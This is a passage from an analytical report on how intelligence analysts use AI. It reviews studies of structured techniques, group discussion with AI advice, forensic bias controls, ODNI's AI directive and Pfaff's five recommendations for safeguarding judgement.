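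Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with a neat problem is unlikely to help with a murky one. That seems right for weighing evidence. But ACH is also meant to make analysts think of explanations they have overlooked, and the trial could not test this because the task supplied all four hypotheses.

Later experiments were also discouraging. Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases with vague and unreliable evidence, which is closer to what analysts usually see. People who used ACH were no more consistent in their probability judgements than people who used no technique. Karvetski and Mandel also summarise a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

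In another experiment they describe, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence, and making the overlap more obvious made this worse. AI could add to the problem: if an assistant uses the same informant's report in three summaries, an analyst may enter each summary in its own row of the matrix.

### Correcting and averaging the judgements

Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' estimates far more than ACH did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61 percent below the original error. Averaging the estimates of just two or three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging all 50.

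These gains are less impressive than they look, because many of the original estimates were far too high and both steps pull extreme figures towards the middle. Someone who knew nothing and guessed 25 percent for every tribe would have been off by an average of only 13.5 points. The 50 analysts' combined estimates were more accurate than that, and larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately, so their average contained real information.

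An organisation can apply the same arithmetic to analysts who use AI, provided it collects their estimates before they see the AI's answer. Averaging the estimates before analysts use any structured technique may also be wise, because in one of the experiments that Karvetski and Mandel summarise, the combined judgements of people acting as analysts were more accurate before they used ACH than after.

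### Devil's advocates and debiasing training

A devil's advocate argues against the group's view regardless of their own opinion. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than people who were told to disagree. A role-player may be easier to dismiss because everyone knows they don't mean it. The same could be true of a language model told to object. Participants in the group experiment described earlier found the model's effect on their decisions subtle.

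An analyst can use the technique of considering the opposite alone. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people imagined how they would have responded to a piece of evidence if it had supported the other side. This made them less inclined to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. An analyst could ask whether an AI's argument would have seemed as strong if it had supported the opposite conclusion. The experiment did not involve AI, so it cannot show whether the technique would help people notice a chatbot's weak reasoning.

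Training has the clearest measured effect on accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. A debiasing course of less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with those who had not taken it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. An improvement of this size would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188.

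That gain is modest, but the training took only an hour. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training. Feedback may help reduce bias too. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Morewedge and colleagues in which people played a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it and gave them personal feedback. A single session reduced the bias immediately, and the effect lasted at least two months.

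Both kinds of training predate today's AI assistants. They may improve analysts' own first judgements, which would help with or without an AI. Neither experiment tested whether trained people are better at rejecting wrong advice from an AI.

### Recording evidence before seeing the context

Forensic scientists have tried to protect their judgement by controlling what they see and when. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, finding features in the unclear Madrid print because they had seen them in Mayfield's.

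Some laboratories now follow a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners record the features of the crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's sample, and document any changes they make afterwards.

There is better evidence for the problem than for this remedy. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues showed five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had judged to match years earlier, but told them the prints came from the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer declared a match. This shows that context can sway experts, though five people are too few to show how often. The experiment also did not test whether a fixed order would have prevented this effect.

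A computer's ranking can also become part of the context that sways examiners. In 2012, Dror and colleagues reported an experiment in which 23 examiners used a database that lists possible matches for a print. The researchers varied where the true match appeared in the list. Examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

An intelligence service could borrow this procedure by having analysts note what the original reports say, and how reliable each source is, before they open the AI's interpretation. This differs slightly from recording a conclusion first. An analyst who has written down only observations has no answer to defend, so they might find it easier to accept the AI's interpretation when it is right. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI, and the courtroom experiment gives reason to doubt that a written record would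 help much.

### Discussing the AI's answer in a group

Analysts rarely publish an assessment without consulting colleagues, who may notice errors they missed. Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested this in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* with 46 master's students who solved 19 logic puzzles. Some worked alone with a simulated AI and others worked in groups of four. The AI gave the right answer to 13 puzzles, including the first nine, which gave people reason to trust it.

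All participants first answered each puzzle privately. Some groups then discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, while others discussed it afterwards. The paper refers to six groups, but its results imply there were seven.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| The AI | 68% |
| Individuals with the AI | 69% |
| Discussion-first groups: members' private answers combined | 50% |
| Discussion-first groups: after discussion | 58% |
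| Discussion-first groups: after seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| AI-first groups: final answer | 79% |

Groups were more accurate than individuals using the same AI, and their members were less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer relied on it least, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Individuals who judge before seeing the AI's answer face the same trade-off.

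Natali and colleagues' figures seem to contradict their conclusion that discussion is the most powerful way to improve people's performance. In the groups that started with discussion, it added 8 percentage points, while the AI's answer, together with another minute of talking, added 17. The groups' advantage over the AI was also not statistically significant, and with so few groups, the gap between 75 and 79 percent could easily be chance.

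The results are still a reason to prefer a discussion to a lone reviewer when mistakes would have serious consequences. However, the members of a real team might all have prepared with the same assistant. They might then bring the same error to the meeting and take their agreement as confirmation.

### Letting an AI fill in the matrix

AI could also carry out the older techniques for analysts. *Case for analytic tradecraft reform*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes testing rival hypotheses as slow work that AI tools can now do at scale, but it gives no evidence that this makes assessments more accurate. No published experiment appears to have compared the accuracy of working analysts who used AI to carry out ACH with that of analysts who did it by hand.

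AI might help analysts apply the ACH rating rule consistently. Only one of the 25 ACH users in the British trial did so throughout. Across both groups, four of the five analysts who rated evidence consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who did not. These samples are very small, and careful people may be better at both rating evidence and choosing the tribe. Even an AI that applied the rule perfectly would ignore supporting evidence and past frequencies, because the method requires it.

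A greater worry is that the ratings are judgement calls. In the troop example, a bluff comes first with −1 and an attack second with −2. Suppose the AI rates the blood supplies as −2 instead of −1 against a bluff, and the lack of a call-up as −1 instead of −2 against an attack. Both changes are defensible, but together they put an attack first. The analyst would find no error in the arithmetic. As in the farming trial, the AI would have influenced the conclusion through the steps that lead to it.

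Analysts could reduce this risk by listing the hypotheses and rating the evidence themselves, then asking the AI to suggest hypotheses they missed and challenge their ratings. To test this, researchers could give analysts old cases with known outcomes, plant a few bad ratings in the AI's matrix of hypotheses and evidence, and compare analysts who start from that matrix with those who start from their own.

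### What the official rules require

US intelligence agencies have had a common policy on AI since January 2025. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes staff responsible for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients of intelligence data, for example through a watermark, if AI produced or "substantially influenced" it, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. They must also audit their AI systems periodically and ensure that staff have basic AI skills.

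Most of these rules do not apply to free public tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The directive also does not require analysts to work in a particular order, so an analyst can read the AI's conclusion first, agree with it and remain fully accountable.

In December 2024, ODNI separately issued a standard for citing open-source information, as Federal News Network reports. The standard also covers generative AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*. A citation shows where a statement came from, but it would not usually reveal that an AI had suggested how to frame the question.

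These rules may change. In April 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still included the AI directive but noted that all the policies were under review. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reports that new standards are coming, mainly to speed up AI adoption.

The CIA's leaders also want to adopt AI quickly. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, the deputy director says analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI output.

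### Pfaff's five recommendations

Debora Pfaff, of the National Intelligence University, proposes more specific protections in the June 2026 research note in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. The note states that its views are the author's own and not official policy. Pfaff recommends that intelligence leaders:

- require analysts to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used;
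- reinforce or enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques;
- use several AI models together with human judgement;
- train analysts to recognise AI's limitations and evaluate its output critically;
- create audit logs, validation steps and reviews of cases where AI contributed to mistakes.

Labelling AI's contribution works only if analysts notice and report it, which few participants in the farming trial did. A software log would be more reliable than an analyst's memory. It could show, for instance, that the AI had suggested a hypothesis an hour before the analyst wrote it down. Recording prompts is also worthwhile, since their framing can change an AI agent's conclusions.

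The benefit of a label to readers is less clear. In the experiments described earlier, labels helped second readers of mammograms correct somewhat more errors, but wrong advice misled physicians about as much with a label as without one. A label may be most useful to a reviewer who has the time and evidence to check the work.

The case for requiring analysts to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in its present form is weak. Agencies could replace its scoring rule with explicit probabilities and ask analysts to start from how often similar events have happened. The case for dissent is stronger, particularly when a colleague has independently reached a different conclusion rather than been assigned to object.

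Using several models protects analysts less than they might expect, because models from different developers make many of the same errors. The analyst's own judgement is more valuable than the additional models, provided that the analyst forms it before seeing the models' answers.

There is little evidence on whether AI literacy training works. Errors planted in a language model's output still misled physicians who had taken an AI literacy course, though they might have done worse without it. The forecasting tournaments suggest that a short course in probability could be a better use of time. ODNI already requires agencies to train analysts on its analytic standards every year, so agencies could add practice cases to that training in which the AI is sometimes wrong and analysts find out immediately whether they caught the error.

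Audits would be the most informative of the five measures if they covered the analysts as well as the AI. Auditing the analysts again requires a record of what they thought before they saw the AI's answer.

Reviewing only the failures would also be misleading, because an AI that contributed to eight of an agency's ten worst assessments may have contributed to 80 percent of the good ones too. Some effects may not show up as failures. In the essay *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital tools which reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this rarely causes an immediate error. An agency would have a better chance of noticing such effects if it reviewed a random sample of assessments every year, including the ones that turned out to be right.
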